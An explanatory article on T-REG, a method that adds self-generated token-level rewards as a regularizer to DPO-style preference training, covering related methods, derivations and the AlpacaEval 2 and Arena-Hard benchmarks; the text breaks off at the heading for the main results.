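# T-REG: preference optimization regularized by self-generated token-level rewards

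## Whole-answer preferences and the search for token-level credit before T-REG

T-REG, short for token-level reward regularization, is a method for training large language models on preferences between answers. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2024), a team of four at Zoom Communications, proposed it in *T-REG* and presented the paper at ACL 2025, a computational linguistics conference. People and programs that compare answers usually judge each one as a whole, but a language model writes its answer in small steps, and some steps affect the answer's quality far more than others. T-REG addresses this mismatch.

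A language model writes an answer one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. At each step, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and the tokens so far, and draws the next token from that distribution. Developers first train the model on a large body of text and then on good sample answers, with the second stage called supervised fine-tuning. After that, they train it on preferences between answers, partly because people find it easier to pick the better of two answers than to write an ideal one.

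### Training on preference pairs

A preference pair consists of a prompt $x$, a chosen answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses such pairs in two stages. Developers first fit a reward model, a network that gives a whole answer a single score, the sequence-level reward $r(x,y)$. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, links these scores to the choices people make:

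$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Two answers with equal scores each win half the time, and an answer that scores 2 points higher wins about 88% of the time. The win rate depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding the same constant to both doesn't change it.

In the second stage the model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm, usually proximal policy optimization (PPO), makes high-scoring answers more probable. The model in training goes by the name of the policy, $\pi_\theta$. It maximizes

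$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big),$$

where the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the policy's starting point and the KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution lies from another. The number $\beta$ sets the price of drifting: a large $\beta$ holds the policy close to the reference model, a small one lets it move further. Without the penalty, the policy could drift to answers unlike any that the reward model learned to score, or collapse onto a handful of high-scoring ones.

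Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that developers can skip both the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning. Their method, DPO, starts from the fact that the best policy for the objective above has a known form, $\pi^*(y \mid x) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta} / Z(x)$. Solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

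The term $Z(x)$ is a sum over all possible answers, which is far too expensive to compute. But it depends on the prompt alone, so it cancels when the Bradley-Terry model subtracts one reward from the other. What remains is a loss that contains only the policy and the reference model. Write $\hat r(x,y) = \beta \log\big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x) / \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$ for the reward that the current policy implies. The loss is then

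$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_w) - \hat r(x,y_l)\big)\big].$$

Each training step pushes the log-probability of the chosen answer up and that of the rejected answer down. DPO scales both pushes by $\beta$ and by a sequence weight, $w = \sigma(\hat r(x,y_l) - \hat r(x,y_w))$. At the start of training the policy equals the reference model, so both rewards are zero and the weight is 0.5. The weight rises to about 0.88 when the policy ranks a pair wrongly by a reward margin of 2, and falls to about 0.12 when it ranks a pair correctly by the same margin. When Rafailov and colleagues left the weight out, the language model could degenerate.

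### One verdict spread over many tokens

The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, and the logarithm turns the product into a sum. The same loss therefore also reads

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\sum_{t} \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_{w,t} \mid x, y_{w,<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{w,t} \mid x, y_{w,<t})} - \sum_{t} \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_{l,t} \mid x, y_{l,<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{l,t} \mid x, y_{l,<t})}\right)\right],$$

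where $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before position $t$. Each summand is an implicit token reward: $\beta$ times the log-ratio of one token's probability under the policy to its probability under the reference model. The loss depends only on the difference between the two totals. A total of −2 over twenty tokens may come from a single token at −2 or from all twenty at −0.1, and the loss is the same. The gradient makes no distinction either. Within a pair it multiplies the log-probability gradient of every chosen token by $+\beta w$ and that of every rejected token by $-\beta w$.

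Suppose someone asks at what temperature water boils at sea level, and whether that changes on a mountain. The chosen answer reads "At sea level, 100 °C. Higher up it boils sooner." The rejected answer reads "Water boils at 90 °C at sea level. On a mountain the air pressure is lower, so the boiling point drops." The rejected answer is better except for its one wrong number. DPO pushes down "90", as it should, but it also pushes down the correct explanation about air pressure with the same coefficient. If the two answers had matched word for word up to the number, the terms for the shared opening would have cancelled and the push would have begun at the error, but separately sampled answers rarely match that way.

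Credit assignment is the problem of working out which tokens earned or lost the reward given to the whole answer. Training DPO on many preference pairs partly helps with this. A sentence about air pressure will also appear in chosen answers, where training pushes its probability up instead of down, while a boiling point of 90 °C at sea level should appear mostly in rejected ones. But this is only a statistical by-product, and no term in the loss rewards assigning credit correctly. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, describes DPO as leaving token-level credit assignment implicit.

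Spreading the training signal across all tokens may also be inefficient. According to *Token-Importance Guided Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), if only some tokens affect the reward, any drift from the reference model on the others uses up part of the KL allowance without increasing the reward. This argument assumes that tokens divide cleanly into critical and non-critical ones, which is only roughly true of real answers. In *Selective Preference Optimization via Token-Level Reward Function Estimation*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 score the tokens of 1,000 samples from an instruction-following dataset and a question-answering one. In the chosen answers of the instruction data, the top 35.6% of tokens held 80% of the reward, so the reward was concentrated, but much less than in a sentence where a single number decides the preference and every other word is correct.

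### What DPO learns about single tokens

In April 2024 a group that overlapped with DPO's inventors asked what the implicit token rewards mean. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, treated writing as a chain of decisions (a Markov decision process) in which the state $s_t$ is the prompt plus the tokens so far and the action $a_t$ is the next token. Let $V^*(s)$ be the value of a state, meaning the future reward, net of the KL penalty, that the best policy can expect from there. Then

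$$\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)} = r(s_t, a_t) + V^*(s_{t+1}) - V^*(s_t).$$

The left side is the implicit token reward under the best policy. The right side is the token's own reward plus the change the token makes to the answer's prospects. Over a whole answer, the intermediate values of $V^*$ cancel, leaving the total reward minus $V^*(s_0)$. Both answers start from the same prompt, so that term also cancels when they are compared. DPO training therefore fits a token-level reward function even though its data contain no token-level labels. The paper also proves that this form can represent any token-level reward function that fits the Bradley-Terry model, up to an equivalence.

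Reward shaping adds $\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)$ to each token's reward, where $\Phi$ is any function of the state. This changes neither the preferences between whole answers nor the best policy, so preference pairs cannot be used to distinguish the original reward function from the shaped one. The version that DPO arrives at credits each token by how much it changes the expected outcome. A harmless-looking word that commits the sentence to a false claim may therefore be penalized more than the false word itself. The equation also describes an optimal policy. For a policy trained on a finite set of pairs, how close the learned credit comes to the true credit depends on the training data, as Rafailov and colleagues wrote in 2024.

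Their direct evidence consists of worked examples. They trained Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, with DPO on summaries of Reddit posts. They then took a correct summary of a post about a job interview and made a second version, raising the salary offer from 38 thousand to 250 thousand and changing the entry-level position to a management one. The implicit token rewards identified both false passages and stayed about the same elsewhere. They described this evidence as qualitative and asked for a large-scale study.

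Later work gives some reason for caution about implicit rewards, which are computed from a language model's own probabilities. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compared them with rewards from a dedicated scoring layer, using the same data, loss and language model for both. The implicit rewards relied more on superficial token-level cues and often generalized worse. This finding concerns the ranking of whole answers, but DPO scores a whole answer by summing its implicit token rewards, so a weakness in the ranking must come from those token rewards.

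### Four attempts at finer credit in 2024

**TDPO.** Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Token-level Direct Preference Optimization*, began from drift. In experiments on film reviews they saw that a DPO policy moves away from its reference model much faster on rejected answers than on chosen ones. TDPO measures the drift at every position, as the KL divergence between the two models' distributions over the next token, and adds up the positions:

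$$D(x,y) = \sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big).$$

With $u$ for the difference inside DPO's sigmoid, the new loss for a pair is

$$-\log \sigma\big(u - \alpha\beta\,[D(x,y_l) - D(x,y_w)]\big).$$

The first variant, TDPO₁, sets $\alpha$ to 1. TDPO₂ makes $\alpha$ adjustable (0.5 in most of the experiments) and blocks the gradient through $D(x,y_w)$, because that gradient would increase the drift on chosen answers. On a set of human-assistant dialogues, TDPO₂ beat DPO on alignment accuracy, 67.3% to 59.4%, and produced more varied text.

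Despite its name, TDPO has no signal about which tokens are good. It constrains every position, but the log-ratios of all tokens in an answer still share one coefficient. *TGDPO* (2025), which introduces a later method, also notes that no token-level reward guides TDPO.

**RTO.** Reinforced Token Optimization does use such a reward, and optimizes it outright. In ordinary PPO training the learned reward arrives at the last token, and every earlier token receives only the KL penalty. Zhong, Shan and colleagues (2024), in *DPO Meets PPO*, first train one model with DPO and then run PPO on another, paying it at each token

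$$\beta_1 \log \frac{\pi_{\text{dpo}}}{\pi_{\text{ref}}} - \beta_2 \log \frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_{\text{ref}}},$$

where each $\pi$ stands for that model's probability of the token, given the prompt and the tokens before it. The first term is the DPO model's implicit token reward, and the second is the usual penalty for drift. The revised paper of February 2025 adds a sequence-level reward at the last token, which helps to keep answers from growing extremely long or extremely short. Evidently the token rewards alone did not settle length well.

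The theoretical argument for RTO is that token scores can shorten the search for the best answer. Suppose the vocabulary has $A$ tokens, answers have $H$ tokens, and some answer has probability at least $A^{-\xi}$ under the model that acts as judge. A learner that gets only whole-answer scores may need $A^H$ tries to find the best answer, while one that gets token scores needs at most $A^{\min(\xi+1,H)}$. With $A = 2$, $H = 3$ and $\xi = 1$, token scores reduce the bound from eight tries to four. The proof assumes the token scores are exact, since they are the judge's own log-probabilities.

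An ablation in the same paper gives better evidence about practice. Zhong and colleagues moved the token rewards to the ends of sentences, and then to the end of the answer. The length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2, an automated test of instruction following, fell from 27.0% to 23.8% and then to 21.1%. This measure corrects for the judge's bias toward long answers. In another run, they kept the token rewards in place but subtracted their sum at the last token, so that they added up to zero, and the win rate was 27.5%. The benefit therefore came almost entirely from where the reward fell within the answer.

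**SePO.** Selective Preference Optimization, by Yang and colleagues, uses the same kind of score to select which tokens to train on. A model trained with DPO, which they call the oracle, scores each token by $\log\,(\pi_{\text{oracle}}/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. Training then keeps the highest-scoring tokens of the chosen answer and the lowest-scoring tokens of the rejected one, typically 30% of each, and widens the gap between their length-normalized log-probabilities. The loss ignores all other tokens and does not weight the selected ones by their scores.

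An oracle with only 1.1 billion parameters could pick tokens for a policy with 13 billion, but it needed adequate training. When the oracle had seen less than 40% of the preference data, a 1.1-billion-parameter policy ended up worse than before any preference training. For policies of 7 and 13 billion parameters, the threshold rose to 50% and 70% respectively. SePO also did worse on mathematics and code than on writing and general questions, and the authors suspect that training on scattered tokens breaks up the chain of reasoning.

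**TIS-DPO.** Liu, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *TIS-DPO*, keep every token but weight it. Their signal comes from a pair of models, $\pi^+$ with a leaning towards good answers and $\pi^-$ with a leaning towards bad ones:

$$w_t = k\, e^{\mu s_t}.$$

Here $s_t$ is the log-ratio $\log(\pi^+/\pi^-)$ of the two models' probabilities for token $t$, clipped to between −0.5 and 1.5. With $k = 1$, and with $\mu = 1$ for chosen answers and −1 for rejected ones, weights range from about 0.6 to 4.5 in chosen answers and from about 0.2 to 1.6 in rejected ones. Each weight multiplies its token's term in DPO's sum of log-ratios. The loss also includes a weighted version of TDPO's drift term, which made little difference in the ablation.

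The two models can be trained with DPO, one on the original data and one with the labels swapped, or fine-tuned separately on chosen and rejected answers. A variant, TIS-DPO(P), needs no extra training. It prompts a single model in two opposite ways, for example as a harmless assistant and as a harmful one, and compares the token probabilities. T-REG later used the same basic idea.

This prompted variant fared poorly on the original preference data. With Mistral-7B as the base model, a safety classifier passed 80.1% of its answers on one dataset and 61.8% on another, against 81.2% and 63.3% for plain DPO, and GPT-4 preferred its answers to DPO's slightly less than half the time. The version built on DPO-trained models reached 98.7% and 92.6%. With LLaMA2-7B, the prompted variant also finished close to DPO, but its scores match TDPO's in every column except the win rate. This looks like a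 copying error, so the Mistral figures are the safer guide. Liu and colleagues attribute the prompted variant's poor results to a mismatch between the text in the datasets and what the model itself would write. When they trained on the model's own answers, the prompted variant reached 68.3% on the safety measure, against 49.8% for DPO and 81.3% for the DPO-based version.

### The worry about automatic token rewards

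Having people label each token is impractical because an answer can run to thousands of tokens. Token rewards therefore come from AI annotators or from models trained to divide a sequence-level reward among tokens, and Zhou and colleagues point out that both make errors. Methods that optimize these rewards directly, such as RTO, or use them to select tokens for training, such as SePO, pass the errors on to the policy.

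The earlier papers support this. SePO's undertrained oracles harmed performance. In the TIS-DPO ablation, equal weights on all tokens gave 74.9% safe answers and random weights gave 21%, so bad token credit was far worse than none. Rafailov and colleagues found a related effect in 2024 when searching for the answers a DPO model rated most probable. A modest search improved the summaries, but a wider one produced much longer text and lower win rates, which they read as a sign of over-optimization.

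Zhou and colleagues also did not want to leave credit assignment to DPO alone, because they held that its token rewards "often lack direct guidance". They kept the whole-answer loss as the main objective and added token rewards only as weak supervision on how the policy distributes credit. They computed these rewards by giving a single model opposing prompts. Of the signals in TIS-DPO, this one needed the least compute and was the weakest, but Zhou and colleagues applied it to answers sampled from the model itself, which is close to the setting where Liu and colleagues had seen prompting work.

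## How T-REG computes and uses its token rewards

Instruction-tuned language models can already revise text fairly well on request, and T-REG uses this ability to compute its token rewards. For each answer in a preference pair, the reference model computes every token's probability twice, once under a prompt to improve the answer and once under a prompt to make it worse. The token's reward is positive if it is more probable under the first prompt and negative if it is more probable under the second. Zhou and colleagues then add a term based on these rewards to the DPO loss.

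### The two revision prompts

Both prompts use the same template, which contains the user's question, the complete answer, and an instruction to rewrite that answer to make it better or worse. The rewrite should closely resemble the original but differ in one or more of helpfulness, correctness, coherence and verbosity. A short description specifies which version to write. In the published template, it is "helpful, correct, coherent, concise" for the better version and "unhelpful, incorrect, incoherent, verbose" for the worse one.

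T-REG puts the original answer where the revision would go, without having the model generate one, and records the probability that the reference model gives to each token under each prompt. The two probabilities estimate how likely the model would be to keep that token when improving the answer and when making it worse. Since the rewrite should stay close to the original, the model can copy most tokens under either prompt, so their two probabilities should be nearly equal. The large differences should appear where an editor would make changes.

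The revision prompts are more specific than the general roles in TIS-DPO(P) because they include the entire answer being evaluated. A token's score can therefore reflect text that comes later in the answer, unlike an ordinary next-token probability.

The design has two limits. The reference model can mark a wrong boiling point as an error only if it has learned the right one, so the rewards are only as accurate as the model's knowledge. The template also fixes which qualities count as good. For example, it favors concise answers even if a dataset's annotators preferred long ones, in which case the token rewards would conflict with the preference pairs.

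### From two probabilities to one reward

Let $p_{\text{better}}$ and $p_{\text{worse}}$ be the probabilities of token $y_t$ under the two prompts, in each case given the earlier tokens of the original answer. The self-generated token reward is

$$r_t = \sigma\!\left(\log \frac{p_{\text{better}}}{p_{\text{worse}}}\right) - 0.5 = \frac{p_{\text{better}}}{p_{\text{better}} + p_{\text{worse}}} - 0.5.$$

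The second form follows because $\sigma(\log a) = a/(1+a)$. Suppose a fair coin decides which of the two prompts is used, and the next token is then drawn. The fraction is the probability, given that token, that the coin chose the prompt for a better answer. Subtracting 0.5 gives a token equally likely under both prompts a reward of zero.

Rewards lie strictly between −0.5 and 0.5. A token three times as probable under the better prompt gets 0.25, and one nine times as probable gets 0.4. Zhou and colleagues squash the log-ratios into this range to keep extreme values from destabilizing training. Some noise remains because the reward depends only on the ratio of the two probabilities. Probabilities of 0.006 and 0.002 give the same reward as 0.6 and 0.2, although a small absolute error would change the first ratio far more.

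The same kind of contrast could come from a strong and a weak model. Zhou and colleagues mention earlier work that pairs a large and a small model from one family, or a more and a less aligned model. They preferred prompts because they need only one model and no further fine-tuning. The scoring model should share the reference model's vocabulary so that both split the answer into the same tokens. Using the reference model itself meets that condition and makes the rewards self-generated.

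### What the scoring costs

Scoring a finished answer is much faster than writing one because the tokens are already there, so the model can compute the probabilities at every position in a single forward pass. T-REG needs two such passes per answer, one for each prompt, or four per preference pair. It trains no additional model, whereas RTO and SePO both begin with a DPO run to obtain their token scores.

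Timings in *SimPO* (Meng, Xia and Chen, 2024) allow a rough estimate of how long T-REG's scoring takes. SimPO is a variant of DPO that needs no reference model. On eight H100 GPUs, it took about 20% less time than a standard DPO implementation, which makes two reference passes per pair. T-REG adds four passes per pair, each over a text about twice as long, because the answer appears once as the text to revise and once as the supposed revision. At that rate, scoring a dataset once would take about 80% as long as a DPO run over the same data. The real figure could well be lower, because passes without training can use larger batches.

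Developers can compute the token rewards before training starts, because the rewards depend on the frozen reference model, the question and the answer, none of which change as the policy learns. The published algorithm puts the scoring inside the training loop, but the scores would be the same. Scoring in advance requires storing one number per token, and the training hardware no longer has to hold the reference model for this purpose. Meng and colleagues point out that DPO could also run its reference passes separately from training, though standard implementations do not. Scoring in advance saves little computation in a single run, since the usual recipe goes through the data only once. It saves more when several runs share the scores, as in a search over settings.

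### The regularizer and its weight

T-REG compares two rewards for each token: the self-generated reward $r_t$ and the implicit token reward $\hat r_t$ that the policy has learned so far. It multiplies them, adds up the products over the answer and puts a minus sign in front, so that minimizing the loss makes the sum larger:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{reg}}(x,y) = -\sum_t r_t\, \hat r_t.$$

As before, $\hat r_t$ is $\beta$ times the log-ratio of the token's probability under the policy to that under the reference model. The reference probability is a constant, so Zhou and colleagues drop it and keep $-\sum_t \beta\, r_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$. This is the ordinary language-model training loss with a weight on each token. Minimizing it raises a token's probability when $r_t$ is positive and lowers it when $r_t$ is negative. Zhou and colleagues later write that T-REG "focuses exclusively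 on high-reward tokens", which is an overstatement because tokens with negative rewards also contribute.

The regularizer applies to the chosen and the rejected answer alike, with the same sign. The full objective, DPO-REG, is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO-REG}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} + \alpha\, \mathbb{E}\big[w\,\big(\mathcal{L}_{\text{reg}}(x,y_w) + \mathcal{L}_{\text{reg}}(x,y_l)\big)\big].$$

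The hyperparameter $\alpha$ sets the overall strength, and Zhou and colleagues tried values of 0.1, 0.25 and 0.5. The factor $w$ is DPO's sequence weight.

Without $w$, the regularizer would grow stronger relative to DPO during training, because DPO's push on a token has size $\beta w$, which shrinks as the ranking improves. Once the policy ranks a pair correctly by a reward margin of 2, an unweighted regularizer with $\alpha = 0.5$ and $r_t = 0.25$ would push about as hard as DPO, at $0.125\beta$. At a margin of 4, it would push about seven times as hard. The unweighted regularizer would also keep pushing down tokens with negative rewards, because its loss keeps falling as their probability approaches zero. Multiplying it by $w$ makes it shrink along with DPO's push. The ablation supports this choice, since a version with a constant weight did not consistently improve on DPO.

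Zhou and colleagues detach $w$ from backpropagation, so the training program treats it as a fixed number when computing gradients. Otherwise training could reduce the loss by changing the weight instead of the token probabilities. If the regularization terms for a pair added up to a negative number, a larger $w$ would lower the loss, and $w$ grows when the policy ranks the pair wrongly. Detaching $w$ also justifies dropping the reference probability, which is constant and so contributes no gradient when its weight is fixed.

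### The combined gradient

Zhou and colleagues do not write out the gradient of the full objective. What follows is a derivation from their published equations, and it has not been compared with their code. For one pair, the DPO part of the gradient is

$$-\beta w\Big[\sum_t \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_{w,t}) - \sum_t \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_{l,t})\Big],$$

where the notation leaves out the prompt and earlier tokens. With $w$ fixed, the regularizer contributes

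$$-\alpha\beta w\Big[\sum_t r_{w,t}\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_{w,t}) + \sum_t r_{l,t}\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_{l,t})\Big].$$

Both parts contain the factor $\beta w$, so they combine into

$$-\beta w\Big[\sum_t (1 + \alpha r_{w,t})\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_{w,t}) - \sum_t (1 - \alpha r_{l,t})\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_{l,t})\Big].$$

T-REG therefore pushes up each token of the chosen answer in proportion to $1 + \alpha r_t$ and pushes down each token of the rejected answer in proportion to $1 - \alpha r_t$. Rewards stay within 0.5 of zero, so T-REG changes DPO's push on any one occurrence of a token by at most 25% at $\alpha = 0.5$ and at most 5% at $\alpha = 0.1$. It could reverse a push only if $\alpha$ were above 2. These bounds assume that the implementation sums the regularizer over tokens, as the equations do. Averaging it over a long answer would make its effect tiny.

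A token with probability 0.6 under the better prompt and 0.2 under the worse one gets a reward of $0.6/0.8 - 0.5 = 0.25$. The table shows the results for this token and two others at $\alpha = 0.5$.

| Token | $p_{\text{better}}$ | $p_{\text{worse}}$ | $r_t$ | Factor on the upward push, if chosen | Factor on the downward push, if rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More probable under the better prompt | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.25 | 1.125 | 0.875 |
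| Equally probable under both | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| More probable under the worse prompt | 0.1 | 0.4 | −0.3 | 0.85 | 1.15 |

In the earlier boiling-water example, if "90" had the probabilities in the last row and a word from the correct explanation had those in the first, T-REG would push "90" down about 31% harder than that word. It would still push down the correct explanation, but less than DPO would.

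The formula also shows how close T-REG is to a token-weighted DPO. Multiplying each token's term inside DPO's sigmoid by $1 + \alpha r_t$ in the chosen answer and by $1 - \alpha r_t$ in the rejected one would give a gradient with the same bracket as above. Only the number in front would differ, because the weights would also enter the calculation of $w$. TIS-DPO puts its weights in the same position but lets them range much more widely, and *TGDPO* later derived similar weights from DPO's rewards. The narrow range of T-REG's weights limits the damage bad token rewards can do. Even if every reward had the wrong sign, each token would still receive at least 75% of DPO's push in the direction the preference label calls for.

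The token rewards within an answer need not sum to zero, so T-REG can change the total weight on the answer as well as how that weight is distributed across tokens. If the tokens of a chosen answer have an average reward of 0.1 and $\alpha = 0.5$, the coefficients on that answer sum to 5% more than under DPO.

### When small changes add up

The 25% limit holds for one token in one answer. Over a whole dataset the rewards can matter more, because the same token often appears in similar contexts in both chosen and rejected answers, where DPO's pushes partly cancel. Suppose a token occurs $c$ times in chosen answers and $d$ times in rejected ones, with the same reward $r$ and sequence weight each time. DPO's net push is proportional to $c - d$. Under T-REG it becomes

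$$c(1 + \alpha r) - d(1 - \alpha r) = (c - d) + \alpha r (c + d).$$

If a token appears 55 times in chosen answers and 45 times in rejected ones, DPO pushes it up with a net strength of 10. If its reward is −0.3 and $\alpha$ is 0.5, T-REG subtracts 15, making the net push −5. The self-generated rewards can therefore determine the direction of the push when the preference data are nearly balanced, but not when they lean strongly one way. At $\alpha = 0.5$, a token with more than 62.5% of its appearances in chosen answers keeps its net upward push whatever its reward. This example is simplified, since real contexts and weights vary, but it shows how a mild regularizer could change which tokens a policy makes more likely.

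When both answers in a pair start with the same tokens, DPO's pushes on those tokens cancel, but T-REG leaves a net push proportional to $\alpha(r_{w,t} + r_{l,t})$. The two rewards for a shared token can differ slightly because each comes from a prompt containing a different full answer.

A token's probability can also move against the push it receives, because all tokens share the model's parameters. Lowering the probability of one answer can therefore lower that of a similar one. According to *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment* (2024), a DPO step raises the chosen answer's probability and lowers the rejected one's only if the inner product of their log-probability gradients is no larger than the squared length of either gradient. Very similar answers can violate this condition. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) illustrates the result with a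 case in which DPO lowers the likelihood of both answers and a third gains probability. T-REG's token weights change the gradients that enter the update, so they could make such failures rarer or more common, and nothing in its equations rules them out.

### Adapting T-REG to SimPO

Zhou and colleagues derived T-REG for DPO but also applied it to SimPO. SimPO replaces DPO's log-ratio with the average log-probability of the answer's tokens and requires the chosen answer to win by a target margin $\gamma$:

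$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|} \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|y_l|} \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) - \gamma\right)\right],$$

where $|y|$ is the number of tokens in an answer. Meng and colleagues also worked out its gradient. The sequence weight becomes

$$s = \sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_l|} \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|y_w|} \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) + \gamma\right),$$

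and the push on each token is $\beta s / |y|$. Under DPO a long answer gets a larger total update than a short one, simply because it has more tokens. Dividing by length removes that effect.

To adapt T-REG to a new base method, Zhou and colleagues adjust the regularizer's sequence weight to match that method's gradient. For SimPO, the factors $1 \pm \alpha r_t$ carry over only if the weight uses $s$ in place of $w$ and is divided by the length of the answer. Without the division, a token with reward 0.25 in a 400-token answer would get a regularizing push ten times as large as SimPO's own, even at $\alpha = 0.1$. SimPO saves computation by training without a reference model, but SimPO-REG loses part of that saving because a frozen copy of the starting model still has to score every answer under the two revision prompts.

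### Whether the regularizer aligns the two kinds of reward

Zhou and colleagues introduce the regularizer as a way to make the token rewards learned by DPO "align with" the self-generated ones, but the equations support this only loosely. For a token with $r_t = 0.25$, an implicit reward $\hat r_t$ of 0.25 gives a product of 0.0625, while an implicit reward of 2 gives 0.5. The regularizer therefore favors the larger value, although the smaller one matches the self-generated reward exactly. A penalty on the squared difference, $(\hat r_t - r_t)^2$, would be smallest when the two rewards were equal. The product instead keeps growing as the implicit reward increases in magnitude, as long as the two rewards share a sign. In practice, the shrinking sequence weight slows this growth.

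The method also doesn't guarantee that a token's implicit and self-generated rewards have the same sign. When $\alpha = 0.5$, a token in a chosen answer with a self-generated reward of −0.3 still receives an upward push, at 85% of DPO's strength. Training on that pair alone would tend to give the token a positive implicit reward. A negative implicit reward would have to come from other pairs, through the shared parameters and the near-cancellations described above. The regularizer thus moves the implicit rewards toward the self-generated ones without fitting them. This agrees better with the ACL abstract, where Zhou and colleagues call the token rewards a "weak supervision signal".

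## What the experiments on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard found

Zhou and colleagues tested T-REG on two open instruction-tuned models, Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Google's Gemma-2-9B-it. They took their preference pairs from the SimPO paper, for which each model wrote five answers to every prompt in UltraFeedback, a public dataset, and a reward model called ArmoRM scored them. The highest-scoring answer became the chosen one and the lowest-scoring the rejected one. An AI judge then graded the trained models, so the results reflect human judgment only indirectly.

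Zhou and colleagues relied on the SimPO paper's extensive search for training settings and tuned only T-REG's strength, $\alpha$. RTO, SePO and TDPO had no published results on these two models, so Zhou and colleagues trained them too, searching for the best settings within the ranges that each method's inventors recommend.

### The two benchmarks

AlpacaEval 2 has 805 instructions that resemble what people typed into an early chatbot demo. The tested model and GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, both answer each instruction. A judge built on GPT-4 Turbo then estimates the probability that the tested model's answer is better, and the raw win rate is the average of these probabilities.

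This judge likes long answers. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, asked GPT-4 Turbo to be concise and then to be detailed, and its raw win rate against its own ordinary answers went from 22.9% to 64.3%. To correct for this, they fitted a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts:

$$P(\text{win}) = \sigma\left(\theta + \phi \tanh\frac{\Delta\ell}{\mathrm{sd}(\Delta\ell)} + \psi\,\gamma_x\right).$$

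Here $\theta$ is the model's general quality, $\Delta\ell$ is how much longer its answer is than the opponent's, $\gamma_x$ is the difficulty of the instruction, and $\phi$ and $\psi$ are fitted coefficients. The length-controlled win rate is the average of this formula over all instructions with $\Delta\ell$ set to zero. If $\phi$ were 0.5, an answer one standard deviation longer than the opponent's would win an otherwise even comparison 59% of the time, and the correction removes that advantage. With the correction, GPT-4 Turbo's win rate varied only between 41.9% and 51.6% across the requests for concise and detailed answers. However, the method needs both long and short answers from each model. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out that AlpacaEval doesn't check for this and may give bad estimates when a model's answers don't vary this way.

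Arena-Hard has 500 harder prompts, many of them technical. In *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024) filtered them from 200,000 prompts on Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote for the better of two anonymous models' answers. Each model's answers are compared with those of an older GPT-4 from March 2023. The usual judge, GPT-4 Turbo, first works out its own answer and then rates the two on a five-point scale, once in each order. Across 20 models, the resulting ranking had a correlation of 0.93 with Chatbot Arena's, compared with 0.92 for length-controlled AlpacaEval 2.

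The ordinary Arena-Hard score has no correction for length. When Li and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct for more detail, its score rose from 44.5 to 53.5. With an optional correction for length and formatting, the score fell slightly, from 41.7 to 39.8. Zhou and colleagues do not mention using that correction.

A model can look much stronger on one benchmark than on the other. Before Zhou and colleagues trained it on preferences, Gemma had a length-controlled win rate of 51.1% on AlpacaEval 2, higher than the 35.3% Dubois and colleagues list for the March 2023 GPT-4. But on Arena-Hard, Gemma won only 40.8% of its direct comparisons with that version of GPT-4. Differences between methods applied to the same base model are therefore more informative than the absolute scores.

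Both benchmarks were still in use in 2026. *Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization* (2026) uses AlpacaEval 2 with the same two base models as T-REG, and *AdaDPO* (2026) reports results on both benchmarks. AlpacaEval 2 scores are unusually sensitive to preference training. In *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026), they changed about ten times as much as scores on the other benchmarks. Arena-Hard has moved to a second version, which compares models against o3-mini and uses Gemini 2.5 or GPT-4.1 as the judge.

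Old results can also reverse under newer judges. *LSC-DPO* (2026) reports a re-evaluation of the models that *SimPO* trained from the base version of Llama-3-8B. Under two current judging setups for Arena-Hard, every preference-trained model scored below the supervised fine-tuned model it started from, although the same models had improved on AlpacaEval 2. T-REG started from the Instruct version, so this result does not apply to it directly, but it makes the choice of judge a serious concern for the Arena-Hard scores.

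### The main results

All scores below are win rates in percent, from the December 2024 version of the paper. "LC" means length-controlled.

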